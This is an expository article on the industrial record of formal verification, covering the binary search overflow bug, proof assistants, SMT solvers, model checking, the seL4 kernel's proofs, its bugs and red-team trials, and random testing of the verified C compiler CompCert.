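# The industrial track record of formal verification and its lessons for AI

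## What formal verification establishes, and what counts as evidence that it works

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to show that software or hardware meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do or must never do. Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected, whereas a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought of. "Formal methods" is a broader term for any technique that describes or analyses a system with mathematical logic, and some of these techniques are much less rigorous than proof.

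Engineers have applied formal verification for more than thirty years, to processors, aircraft, trains, spacecraft, cloud services and smart contracts. Two of the best-known verified programs are the operating system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to software testing, counts both among the "islands of success" in a field that otherwise had very limited practical impact. He thinks the field's impact may soon grow, because AI systems have become good at writing proofs. The value of these proofs depends on what they cover and what they leave out, which a seventeen-line program can illustrate.

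### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, and looks at the element midway between them. If that element is too small, *low* moves to just past the middle; if it is too large, *high* moves to just before it. The search ends when the program finds the key or when no positions remain. Its specification is short: given a sorted list and a key, return a position where the key stands, or a negative number if it stands nowhere. The line that matters computes the midpoint, rounding down:

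mid = (low + high) / 2

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass through the loop. The invariant here is that the key, if it is in the list, lies between *low* and *high*. If *low* ≤ *high*, then 2·*low* ≤ *low* + *high* ≤ 2·*high*, and halving and rounding down gives *low* ≤ *mid* ≤ *high*, so the program reads an element inside the current range. Because the list is sorted, the part the program discards cannot contain the key. Each unsuccessful pass removes at least the position *mid* from the range, so the loop must end.

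The argument works for any *mid* from *low* to *high*, though choosing a position other than the middle might make the search slower. One could therefore write a more abstract program with the step "choose some position from *low* to *high*", prove that program correct, and then prove separately that the midpoint formula always chooses a position in that range. The second proof is a refinement proof, which shows that every behaviour of the detailed system is one that the abstract description allows.

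The proof no longer holds when the program runs on a computer that stores integers in 32 bits, where the largest is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If *low* is 1.5 billion and *high* is 2 billion, the midpoint should be 1.75 billion. But their sum, 3.5 billion, does not fit, so it wraps around to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a valid list position. The proof used the step 2·*low* ≤ *low* + *high*, which assumes that the program's plus sign means ordinary addition. That is true only while the sum stays within 2³¹ − 1. Writing *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2 instead keeps every intermediate result in range and gives 1.75 billion.

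In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported an error in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. The error had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same error into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. It appears only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s, so the tests missed it too. Bloch's fix for C also had to be corrected, because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined. In 2008 he credited Antoine Trux of Nokia with pointing this out.

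A machine-checked proof would not have caught the overflow error by itself. A post on the Frama-C mailing list describes verifying a tutorial's binary search in C under an "exact" integer model, in which overflow cannot occur. The error is easy to find once a tool is set to model machine arithmetic. The *Overflow Checking* page in the documentation for Gobra, a Go verifier, describes an optional check that flags the line that computes the midpoint and accepts the corrected one. The documentation for SBV, a Haskell library that uses an automatic solver to check properties of programs, gives two positions, 1,073,741,832 and 1,107,296,257, whose computed midpoint is negative.

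### Four families of technique

No tool can decide, for every program and every property of its behaviour, whether the program has that property. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) traces this limit to results by Church and Turing around 1936 and by Rice in the 1950s. Every practical tool gives something up, and the main families of tools differ in what they give up.

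In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person writes the specification and the proof, and the machine checks every step. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* with a function simplified from Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. The function replaces a number *x* by its remainder on division by 3,329, using two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. Their tool Aeneas translates the program into Lean in a form where any arithmetic step may fail. The theorem is that for every *x* below 2 × 3,329, no step fails and the result is the right remainder. One command works through the steps and leaves three things to prove: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the answer is correct. The proof therefore cannot be completed without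 addressing overflow, which Bentley's proof passed over. Lean proves all three automatically. Larger proofs take much human labour, and Donaldson adds that one never knows how close a proof is to completion, since a minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery that must then be added to every theorem that depends on it.

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus require less work from the programmer, who usually doesn't have to write out the individual steps of the proof. Instead, the programmer annotates the code with loop invariants and with conditions that must hold before and after each function. The verifier turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The limitation of this approach is that proofs can be unstable. A change that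 doesn't affect the code's meaning, such as renaming a variable, can make a proof that used to succeed fail or run out of time.

In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) found one cause of unstable solver results. A solver given the rule that *f*(*x* + 1) > *f*(*x*) for all *x*, together with *f*(0) > 0 and *f*(3) < 0, can find the contradiction by applying the rule at 0, 1 and 2. Because a solver could apply such rules for ever, it counts how many applications separate a new term from the original formulas, and stops at a limit. If two routes of different length lead to the same term, the count can depend on which route the solver took first, so the same problem may end in a proof or in "unknown". A new way of counting, now built into the solver Z3, cut such changes of outcome by 94% on the most unstable part of a standard benchmark.

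Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the order of the statements in solver problems from three sources and measured how much the running times of two solvers varied. By their threshold, which they call arbitrary, at most 9% of randomly chosen problems in any group were unstable, and at most 29% of hard ones. Even a small share of unstable problems is a large nuisance in a big project, which depends on a great many problems succeeding together. Upgrading the solver can also break proofs. *Sundance* (2026), a paper on a simpler solver, reports that one upgrade of Z3 broke proofs in Verus's standard library, in its tests and in six projects built on it.

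In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a finite model and states a property, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The model checker explores every state the model can reach, so nobody has to write a proof. If the property fails, the checker returns the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. The number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem researchers call state explosion. Ten components with ten states each already allow ten billion combinations. How much a remedy helps depends on how the components are connected. Donaldson notes that treating interchangeable components as one reduces the number of states by a factorial factor when every component is connected to every other, but only by a linear factor when they form a ring. A model checker's result applies to the model, so somebody still has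 to show that the running code matches it.

Sound static analysis needs the least input, just the program's text and a class of errors, such as overflow. The analyser computes an overestimate of what the program can do, so it misses no error of that class. If it can establish only that *low* and *high* lie between 0 and 2,147,483,647, their sum may be too large, and it warns of overflow. That warning is correct for Java's library, but the analyser also gives it for a program whose lists never exceed a thousand entries, unless it can work out that limit from the text. False alarms like this waste programmers' time, and if there are many, people stop using the tool. Some designers therefore accept a few well-defined gaps in coverage, a compromise that Bernardi and colleagues discuss under the name "soundiness".

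### Three ways a verified system can fail

A verified system's trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real system. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) gives a typical list for a verified compiler: the theorem prover is sound, the processor behaves as its official specification requires, and an unverified linker correctly joins the compiled driver to other code. Ho and colleagues trust the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, the Lean kernel, and hand-written descriptions of processor instructions. They don't have to trust the proofs, because the kernel checks them, so they can leave most of the proof writing to AI agents. People still have to check whether the specification is right and covers the properties that matter, and what the theorems assume.

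*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best early study of what goes wrong in verified systems. The researchers examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the layer of code between the verified part and the operating system. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the verified protocols. The bugs, like the failures of other verified systems, fall into three groups.

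**The specification is wrong.** IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not read the consistency property as including this guarantee, so "wrong" here means that the specification required less than a user would expect. A proof checker cannot detect this. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about security: if designers wrongly trust a component and write that assumption into the specification, the proof will still succeed. The article also warns that a team whose proof fails shortly before a release may weaken the specification until it passes. Published standards can have defects too, and reviewers found some in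 *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a study of checkers built by AI agents.

**An assumption is false.** Binary search is one example, and a crash in Verdi is another. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The function at fault came from verified code, but the proof did not cover how much stack it would use. Assumptions about the checking tools can also be false. Two of the IronFleet bugs could make the tools accept incorrect programs, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes flaws in a verifier's front end that each let a false statement pass as proved.

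**The part that failed was never verified.** Verdi saved its state to disk through unverified code, which erased the old copy before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. A proof can also leave out a property. Ho and colleagues prove that their cryptographic code computes the right answers, but not that it avoids leaking secrets through timing, which they leave to other methods.

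The last two groups overlap, because a proof usually assumes that the unverified code around it works. A failure belongs in the unverified group if extending the proof to the failing code or property would have prevented it, and in the false-assumption group if the proof relied on a wrong model of the arithmetic, the hardware or the tools.

### The evidence and its biases

The benefit of formal verification is hard to measure because nobody observes the bugs that a proof prevents. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and respond with a collection of industrial success stories. Such case reports, usually written by the teams themselves, are the most plentiful kind of evidence. They show what skilled teams can do, but not how often such efforts succeed, because teams publish their successes and seldom write about projects they abandon. Suppose 100 companies try formal verification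 and 10 succeed. If all 10 write about it, along with 2 of the other 90, the literature will show 10 successes in 12 attempts. Nobody knows the real figures, and this bias affects almost everything written on the subject. Donaldson is a partial exception because he says plainly where his own verification tool fell short, but he acknowledges that he is describing only the experience of one career.

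Random testing by outsiders is harder to slant. Testers run a verified program on huge numbers of generated inputs and count the failures. The count depends on how thoroughly they test, which inputs their generator can produce, and how much testing the program has already been through. It also needs a comparison to be meaningful. Fonseca and colleagues compared the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems they studied with the many known in unverified systems, but cautioned that 3 systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for generalising. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argued that verified systems should instead be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to find which technique produces the most reliable software for given resources. Very little of the evidence makes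 that comparison.

Decades of industrial use expose a system to conditions no tester would think of, but they don't isolate the effect of formal verification as a laboratory test can. A company that pays for proofs tends also to pay for careful design and thorough testing, so we can't tell how much of a clean record is due to the proofs. Attacks are useful evidence because attackers are motivated to find flaws that everyone else missed. But attackers prefer valuable targets, so code that nobody has broken may be sound or may hold nothing worth stealing.

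Measurements of cost come mostly from projects that finished and were staffed by specialists, and the tools change during the work, so Ho and colleagues decline to put a figure on their productivity gains. Surveys can in principle reach people who gave up or never started, but those who answer a questionnaire about formal methods are likely to be interested in them already, and they report opinions more reliably than hours. Experiments come closest to what Jones asked for, because a researcher can set the same task under two conditions. However, the tasks have to be small enough to repeat, which usually makes them far smaller than a kernel or a compiler, and when an AI system writes the proofs, its training data may have included similar ones.

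## The seL4 kernel: what was proved and where it is used

Most public information about the operating system kernel seL4 comes from the Trustworthy Systems group, which built and verified it and is now at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. This information is therefore a case report, and such reports tend to be biased. But outsiders can check much of it, because the team released the code and proofs in 2014 and the kernel's maintainers publish their security fixes.

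A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. A single bug there can do arbitrary damage because no other software can contain it. A microkernel includes only the few mechanisms that need privileged mode. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs, and the microkernel keeps those programs from interfering with one another. seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of its creators, calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it offers so little by itself.

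Programs request services from the kernel through system calls. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with six. One gives up the processor, and the other five require a capability, a token that names an object and gives its holder certain rights over it. A program without a capability for a piece of memory cannot read or change it, or request that the kernel do so.

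### Following one system call through the proof

The team finished the central proof in the proof assistant Isabelle on 29 July 2009. It connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. It does this through refinement proofs, like the one showing that the midpoint formula always picks a position in the permitted range. Later work extended the proofs down to the machine code and up to statements about security.

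The *retype* call shows what each link adds. In seL4, a program that wants a new thread or page of memory must supply the space from a free region for which it holds a capability, rather than get it from a store kept by the kernel. *Retype* then turns that space into the requested object. For example, a program with a free region of 65,536 bytes might ask for four pages of 4,096 bytes each.

The abstract specification uses simple mathematical structures such as sets, functions and trees to describe what the call does, but not how. If the region is free and large enough, then after the call it contains four new, non-overlapping pages, and the caller has a capability for each. If the request is bad, the caller gets a specified error and nothing else changes. Where several results would be acceptable, the specification allows the code to produce any of them.

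The executable specification defines the kernel's data structures and algorithms, including how the kernel checks that memory is free to reuse, meaning that nothing in the system still refers to it. Searching the whole system would be slow, so seL4 compares a few pointers in its record of which capability came from which. This shortcut is safe only if the record is always complete and in order. The team's earlier article, also called *seL4*, reports about 80 such invariants. One of them is that every object in use has a capability covering it, in the proper place in the record. Proving an invariant takes a lot of work because the team must prove it for the whole kernel, since a stray write in an unrelated function could break it. According to Klein and colleagues, about 80% of the properties they proved at this level were about preserving invariants.

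The C code brings in pointers and machine arithmetic. If a malicious program asked for 1,048,577 pages, they would need 4,294,971,392 bytes, but a 32-bit multiplication would wrap around and give 4,096. A kernel that didn't check for this overflow would treat the request as small enough to fit. The binary search bug was the same kind of error. The seL4 proof rules it out because the team modelled machine words at their real size and proved that overflow, null pointers and reads outside an array never cause an error. The team had written the C by hand from a Haskell prototype to make it fast, but nobody needs to trust that translation, since the proof is about the C itself.

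A compiler could still turn correct C into incorrect machine code. The team uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Heiser expects it to have bugs. The C standard is also ambiguous, so a compiler may give a line of C a different meaning from the one used in the proof. A separate set of tools therefore proves that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code has in the Isabelle proof. This step depends on a second proof assistant and on SMT solvers, so the result is not a single theorem inside Isabelle, although the two parts fit together logically.

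The code could still correctly implement a bad specification, such as one that let any program retype any other program's memory. The team therefore proved two security properties of the specification, which also hold for the code because of refinement. Integrity means that a program cannot change anything without authority, so our *retype* call can affect only memory that the caller had rights over. Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn anything without authority, so a program in an isolated part of the system should be unable to tell that the four pages now exist. These proofs took much less effort than the first one because they deal with the abstract specification, which is simpler than the code.

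Integrity and confidentiality both depend on how the system is configured. *seL4 Proofs*, a page by the seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, explains that integrity between two components requires that neither has write access to the other. Confidentiality holds only between the separate domains that the scheduler runs in turn, not between arbitrary threads. If an engineer grants capabilities carelessly, an attack can succeed even though the kernel behaves as proved.

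### Assumptions, and how far they have narrowed

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. The proof covered about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, running on a single processor core.

Checking the machine code removed the compiler from this list of assumptions for some versions of the kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* names these as 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists this check only for 32-bit Arm, so a buyer relying on it for RISC-V would need to find out which is right. The proofs still assume that the start-up code, assembly, cache management and hardware work correctly. The machine-code proofs connect to official descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction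 sets in formal logic, but nobody has shown that the chips on sale follow those descriptions. No verified configuration covers the hardware that restricts which parts of memory a device may access.

Timing raises two problems. The first is how long a system call can take, which matters if a car's brakes depend on it. An early analysis gave guaranteed upper limits for an Arm processor, but it went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Sillitoe (2026) describes redoing the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V, which took a recent graduate with no background in formal methods five to six months. The second problem is that a program can time its own memory accesses and infer from the delays how another program has used the shared cache. The formal descriptions of the instruction sets deliberately omit timing, so the confidentiality proof cannot rule out such leaks.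 The kernel's researchers are working on preventing them, under the name "time protection", but *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) still described obstacles to a proof.

The restriction to one core probably matters most in practice, since most new processors have several. A proof is under way for a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

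The name seL4 therefore covers a family of kernels with different proofs. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's list with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. The "fast path" is hand-optimised code for the most common messages between programs. Hypervisor support lets the kernel run guest operating systems such as Linux. The mixed-criticality version limits how much processor time each task can use, so that urgent and less urgent tasks can share a processor.

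| Configuration, one core only | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 board | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor support | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor support | Proved | Proved, confidentiality in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, fast path listed as in progress | Proved | Sources disagree |
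| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved in 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |

Verification coverage has grown in the last two years. The seL4 Foundation's talk *sel4 verification* (2024) listed 18 of 32 configurations as verified. By November 2025, every Arm platform that the kernel supports had a verified configuration, according to the Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). The mixed-criticality kernel, the largest new feature, has taken years. Its proof for RISC-V is finished, and work on the 64-bit Arm version continues. But only the i.MX 6 board has undisputed proofs of every property in the table, and its configuration does not support floating-point arithmetic.

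### Bugs found by the proof, and bugs found since

In their first full account of the proof, in 2009, the developers grouped the bugs by stage of the work. Connecting the abstract specification to the executable one exposed design errors, such as missing checks on user input or an operation that broke an invariant halfway through. Before the team began verifying the C code, student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in it. The proof found 144 more. None of these was an algorithmic flaw, because the previous stage had dealt with those. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates to the code, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. One involved the Arm interrupt controller, which returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for 255, but one place checked for zero.

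The 144 defects found by proof and the 16 found earlier are not a fair comparison of proof with testing, because the 16 came from ordinary early use of the kernel and a serious testing campaign would have found more. The results do show that proof finds routine mistakes as well as deep ones.

The proofs have continued to expose bugs as the team extends them to new versions of the kernel. Two people working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm independently found that the kernel could undo a change to a virtual machine's timer settings. Proofs of the mixed-criticality version revealed several of the issues the maintainers fixed in July 2026.

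The seL4 Foundation's strongest claim is that since 2009 nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. The Foundation has a clear interest in saying so, but finding a counterexample would make any security researcher well known, and the code has been public since 2014. In the release notes, the maintainers also report serious faults in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

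Some of those faults were in configurations without a proof. In July 2024 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null pointer crash, an error that the proof excludes, in a configuration that combined several cores with hypervisor support. The notes for 14.0.0 describe a critical fault in x86 hypervisor support, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program with quite common permissions crash the whole system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a worse fault, also in x86 hypervisor support, that let a malicious guest system run its own code in kernel mode if it cooperated with the program that supervises it.

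The same notes describe a fault that also affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough capabilities could remove a page of memory from use, keep an out-of-date capability for it, and ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still there, and the system crashed. All earlier versions had the fault. The proof assumes that the cache operations work correctly, so it did not require the missing check. By its own definition, the Foundation is right to exclude this fault from its count of defects in verified code. But the team's earlier article had said that seL4 "will never allow anything to crash the kernel" provided that the assumptions hold, and here one did not.

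A second, milder fault affected verified Arm configurations with hypervisor support on. The kernel failed to save one processor register when it switched between guests, so one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proof assumes that context switching, like cache maintenance, works correctly. The next release, 17.0.0, focused on unverified configurations and on code in verified ones that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

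The verified and unverified parts of seL4 make an unusually good comparison because they come from the same project and share a style and much of their code. Almost all the known defects are in the unverified parts. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since hypervisor support and multicore code are harder to write than most of what the proofs cover, and people may use them less, so bugs there can go unnoticed for longer. Still, the difference is hard to explain by careful programming alone, because the same programmers left critical defects in the unverified code.

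### The helicopter and the drones

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, tested seL4 against attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. The attackers took control of a small quadcopter running its original software without much difficulty. The programme's SMACCM project, led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins, rebuilt that software and then applied the same methods to Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter.

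In 2015 a team of professional attackers had six weeks to try to hack the Little Bird helicopter. They had far more access than a real intruder could expect, including access to an isolated part of the onboard computer that handled inessential functions such as the camera. From there they had to reach a system that mattered to the flight. Kathleen Fisher, who had started the programme at DARPA, said afterwards that they could not break out of the isolated part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

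This was a good test of the kernel because the attackers already controlled a program on board, so they had to get past the isolation that the security proofs cover. An attacker starting outside the aircraft might have been stopped by a password or a well-written radio protocol instead. The before-and-after comparison is less informative because the engineers also rebuilt the flight software and communications, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

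DARPA repeated the exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2021, where it invited visitors to "steal this drone". Heiser (2022) records in *The seL4 Report* that all the attacks failed. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried and what access they started with. Someone who knew how to break into a military-grade drone might also have kept the method secret.

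### Present uses

The Foundation says that seL4 has been in continuous deployment for over a decade, but it names few products. It reports on its news page that Riverside Research, a US non-profit that works for the defence and intelligence services, uses seL4 in high-assurance systems. It doesn't say which configuration, so it is unclear whether those systems run a kernel with a complete proof. Heiser reports that the Foundation's own website runs on LionsOS, an operating system that his group at UNSW built on seL4, but he doesn't give the kernel configuration either.

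Neutrality, a European company, is building a cloud platform called Atoll on seL4, intended to give customers mathematical proof that their workloads are isolated from one another. The Foundation describes Atoll as extending the existing proof. It would have to if it runs on ordinary cloud servers, because most of them have multicore x86 processors, and the x86 proof covers only one core and doesn't include hypervisor support or the security properties. An engineer from Neutrality found and fixed the x86 hypervisor fault in version 14.0.0, which suggests the company is already working with the unverified code.

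Adoption has been slow for reasons that have little to do with proof, since building a good system on such a bare kernel takes rare expertise. Heiser writes that most successful deployments so far came either from close collaboration with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several UNSW graduates. LionsOS and similar frameworks are meant to reduce the need for this expertise.

### How far one kernel generalises

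The 2009 result settled a decades-old question by showing that a team can prove the complete functional correctness of a real, fast, general-purpose kernel of about 10,000 lines. As a single example, it does not show how often such attempts succeed.

The team designed seL4 from scratch so that a proof would be possible, rather than trying to prove an existing kernel correct. Most system calls first check the request without changing anything and then carry it out in a phase that cannot fail, so the kernel doesn't have to undo half-finished work. The kernel ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points, where it abandons the current operation and restarts it later, so two activities never overlap inside it. It leaves memory policy, which is complicated, to the programs outside. Few existing systems have these features, and adding them later would often mean a rewrite.

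Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, and that a conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as large, proving a conventional kernel would take about a million times the effort. Dividing the system into a thousand independent modules, each with its own proof, would reduce this to about a thousand times the effort for a microkernel. Heiser calls that kind of saving highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original specification.

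LionsOS is an attempt to make such a division work. Most components in one of its reference designs have fewer than 500 lines of code, and seL4 isolates them from one another, so engineers can verify each one separately. Early trials with automatic verifiers suggest that this is feasible. If it works, the benefit of the seL4 proof will extend well beyond the kernel, but only in systems built from small, isolated components.

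## Random testing of verified software: CompCert and other systems

Over the three years to 2011, researchers at the University of Utah ran randomly generated programs through the C compiler CompCert and ten other compilers, and recorded which compilers failed and where. This was closer to an experiment than most of the public evidence on seL4's bugs, which comes from reports made over many years by people who didn't search every part of the kernel equally hard.

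An optimising compiler translates source code into processor instructions and rewrites the program to make it faster. If the rewriting introduces an error, nobody will find it by reading the source. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria built CompCert to rule out such errors. They wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Rocq so that they could prove theorems about the compiler itself.

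### The theorem and how the proof works

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) sets out two conditions for CompCert's main theorem, semantic preservation. The compiler must succeed in compiling the program, and the program must run without undefined behaviour. If both conditions hold, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Observable behaviour means the program's interactions with the outside world, such as calls to library functions that print or read files, and whether it ever finishes. The theorem therefore allows CompCert to reject a program, and it does not cover speed or a program that reads past the end of an array.

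CompCert translates C to assembly through eight intermediate languages. The first, Clight, is C without side effects inside expressions. C#minor and Cminor make types and memory layout explicit, and CminorSel uses the processor's own operations. RTL breaks expressions into single instructions that work on an unlimited number of temporary variables, and most of the optimisation happens there. LTL replaces the temporaries with real registers and stack slots, Linear turns the graph of instructions into a list, and Mach fixes the layout of the stack.

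Each language has exact rules for how a program's state changes at every step. For each translation, the developers defined when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. They then used a simulation proof to show that whenever two states match and the old program takes a step, the new program can reach a matching state in zero or more steps while producing the same outputs. Repeating the argument for each step covers a whole run, and combining the proofs for all the translations gives the theorem.

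A small LLVM optimisation illustrates what such a proof has to establish. LLVM, a widely used family of compilers, simplifies the test "*x* = *a* or *x* < *b*" to "*x* < *b*" when *a* and *b* are constants and *a* < *b*. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 10, the old program first tests whether *x* is 3 and, if not, whether *x* is below 10, while the new program makes only the second test. A state of the old program matches a state of the new one if every variable has the same value in both and the two programs have reached the same point. The states also match if the old program's test for *x* = 3 has just come out false and the new program has not yet made its test.

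If *x* is 3, the old program's first test succeeds. The new program's test, 3 < 10, also succeeds, so both take the same branch. This step of the proof needs *a* < *b*. If *x* is anything else, the old program's first test fails while the new program does nothing, and then both test *x* < 10 and get the same answer. The proof must also show that the new program cannot wait forever while the old one keeps running, and here it waits for at most one step.

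### What the proof leaves out

Before CompCert's verified compilation passes run, unverified code expands the source program's macros, splits the text into symbols, and, after parsing, simplifies the program and adds type information (a stage the developers call elaboration). Most of the parser is verified. The verified passes produce a data structure describing assembly instructions, some of which stand for several real ones. Unverified code expands these and prints the result as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into an executable program.

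The trusted computing base also includes Rocq, its translation of CompCert into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler. It excludes the search for a good assignment of registers. Unverified code does this search, and CompCert checks the result, so a mistake in the search should make compilation fail rather than produce wrong code.

Two verified systems are not automatically compatible. The seL4 team checks the output of GCC instead of using CompCert because, according to Heiser (quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé), the two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about the meaning of C. Neither project's proof would cover such a difference in assumptions.

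### The Csmith study

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program built by the Utah researchers that writes random C programs. Writing programs with only one correct result was difficult because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results. Csmith builds each program piece by piece and discards any piece that might make the result depend on undefined or unspecified behaviour. It also wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow and forces array positions into range.

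Each finished program prints a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug. The majority could be wrong, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, and the developers fixed most of them. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. The table shows which parts of the compilers contained the bugs. The front end reads the source, the middle end performs optimisations that don't depend on the processor, and the back end produces instructions for a particular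 processor.

| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert, leaving out a handful of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 | 6, all in unverified code |
| Middle end | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 | 2, from a gap in the model of the processor |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | None |

One of the six front-end bugs affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should be true. CompCert 1.6 gave "false" on the PowerPC processor, as if −1 were the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. Leroy's response included extending the verified part of the compiler to cover such conversions.

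The two back-end bugs had a different cause. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, enough for 32,768 bytes. The formal description of the PowerPC omitted this limit because its author expected the assembler to catch numbers that were too large. The assembler did catch them, so nobody got a faulty program, but the description still contained a false assumption about the hardware.

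Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. By early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors. The most common cause of the wrong-code bugs they found in optimisations was a faulty check of whether the optimisation was safe, which is the kind of mistake people find when they attempt a simulation proof. One version of LLVM, for example, rewrote "*x* = 0 or *x* < −3" as "*x* < −3". Its safety check compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293, so the check passed. When *x* is 0, the original condition is true but the rewritten one is false, so the program states no longer match and nobody could complete a simulation proof.

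CompCert is much smaller than GCC and performs fewer optimisations, which must explain part of the difference in bugs, but simplicity alone doesn't seem to explain all of it. TCC, a small compiler that doesn't optimise across statements, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM. CompCert's unverified code also contained bugs, although the same team wrote the verified code.

Testing can also greatly improve an unverified compiler. In a separate run of a million programs, LLVM's rate of wrong-code errors fell from 0.03% in version 2.7 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed many of the bugs Csmith found. A compiler repaired using one generator's findings will naturally do well against that generator, whereas CompCert's middle end needed no such repairs. The researchers estimated that the campaign cost under $1,000 per bug, including salaries, which is the testing half of the comparison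 Jones asked for.

### Later tests of CompCert

Researchers have since tested CompCert with a technique called equivalence modulo inputs. They run a program on some input, change only the parts that did not execute, and check that the compiled program still gives the same output on that input. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), intensive testing with this technique and with Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts.

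Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found by 2022 in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None was in the verified parts. Two were in elaboration, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. The printer put the operands of some rarely used instructions in the wrong order. Another bug, in the code that copies blocks of memory, silently produced wrong programs on four processor families. Random testing of an extended version for the Kalray KVX processor showed that the printer wrote "and" instead of "nand". These are ordinary mistakes, and the paper recommends systematic tests of every case to catch them.

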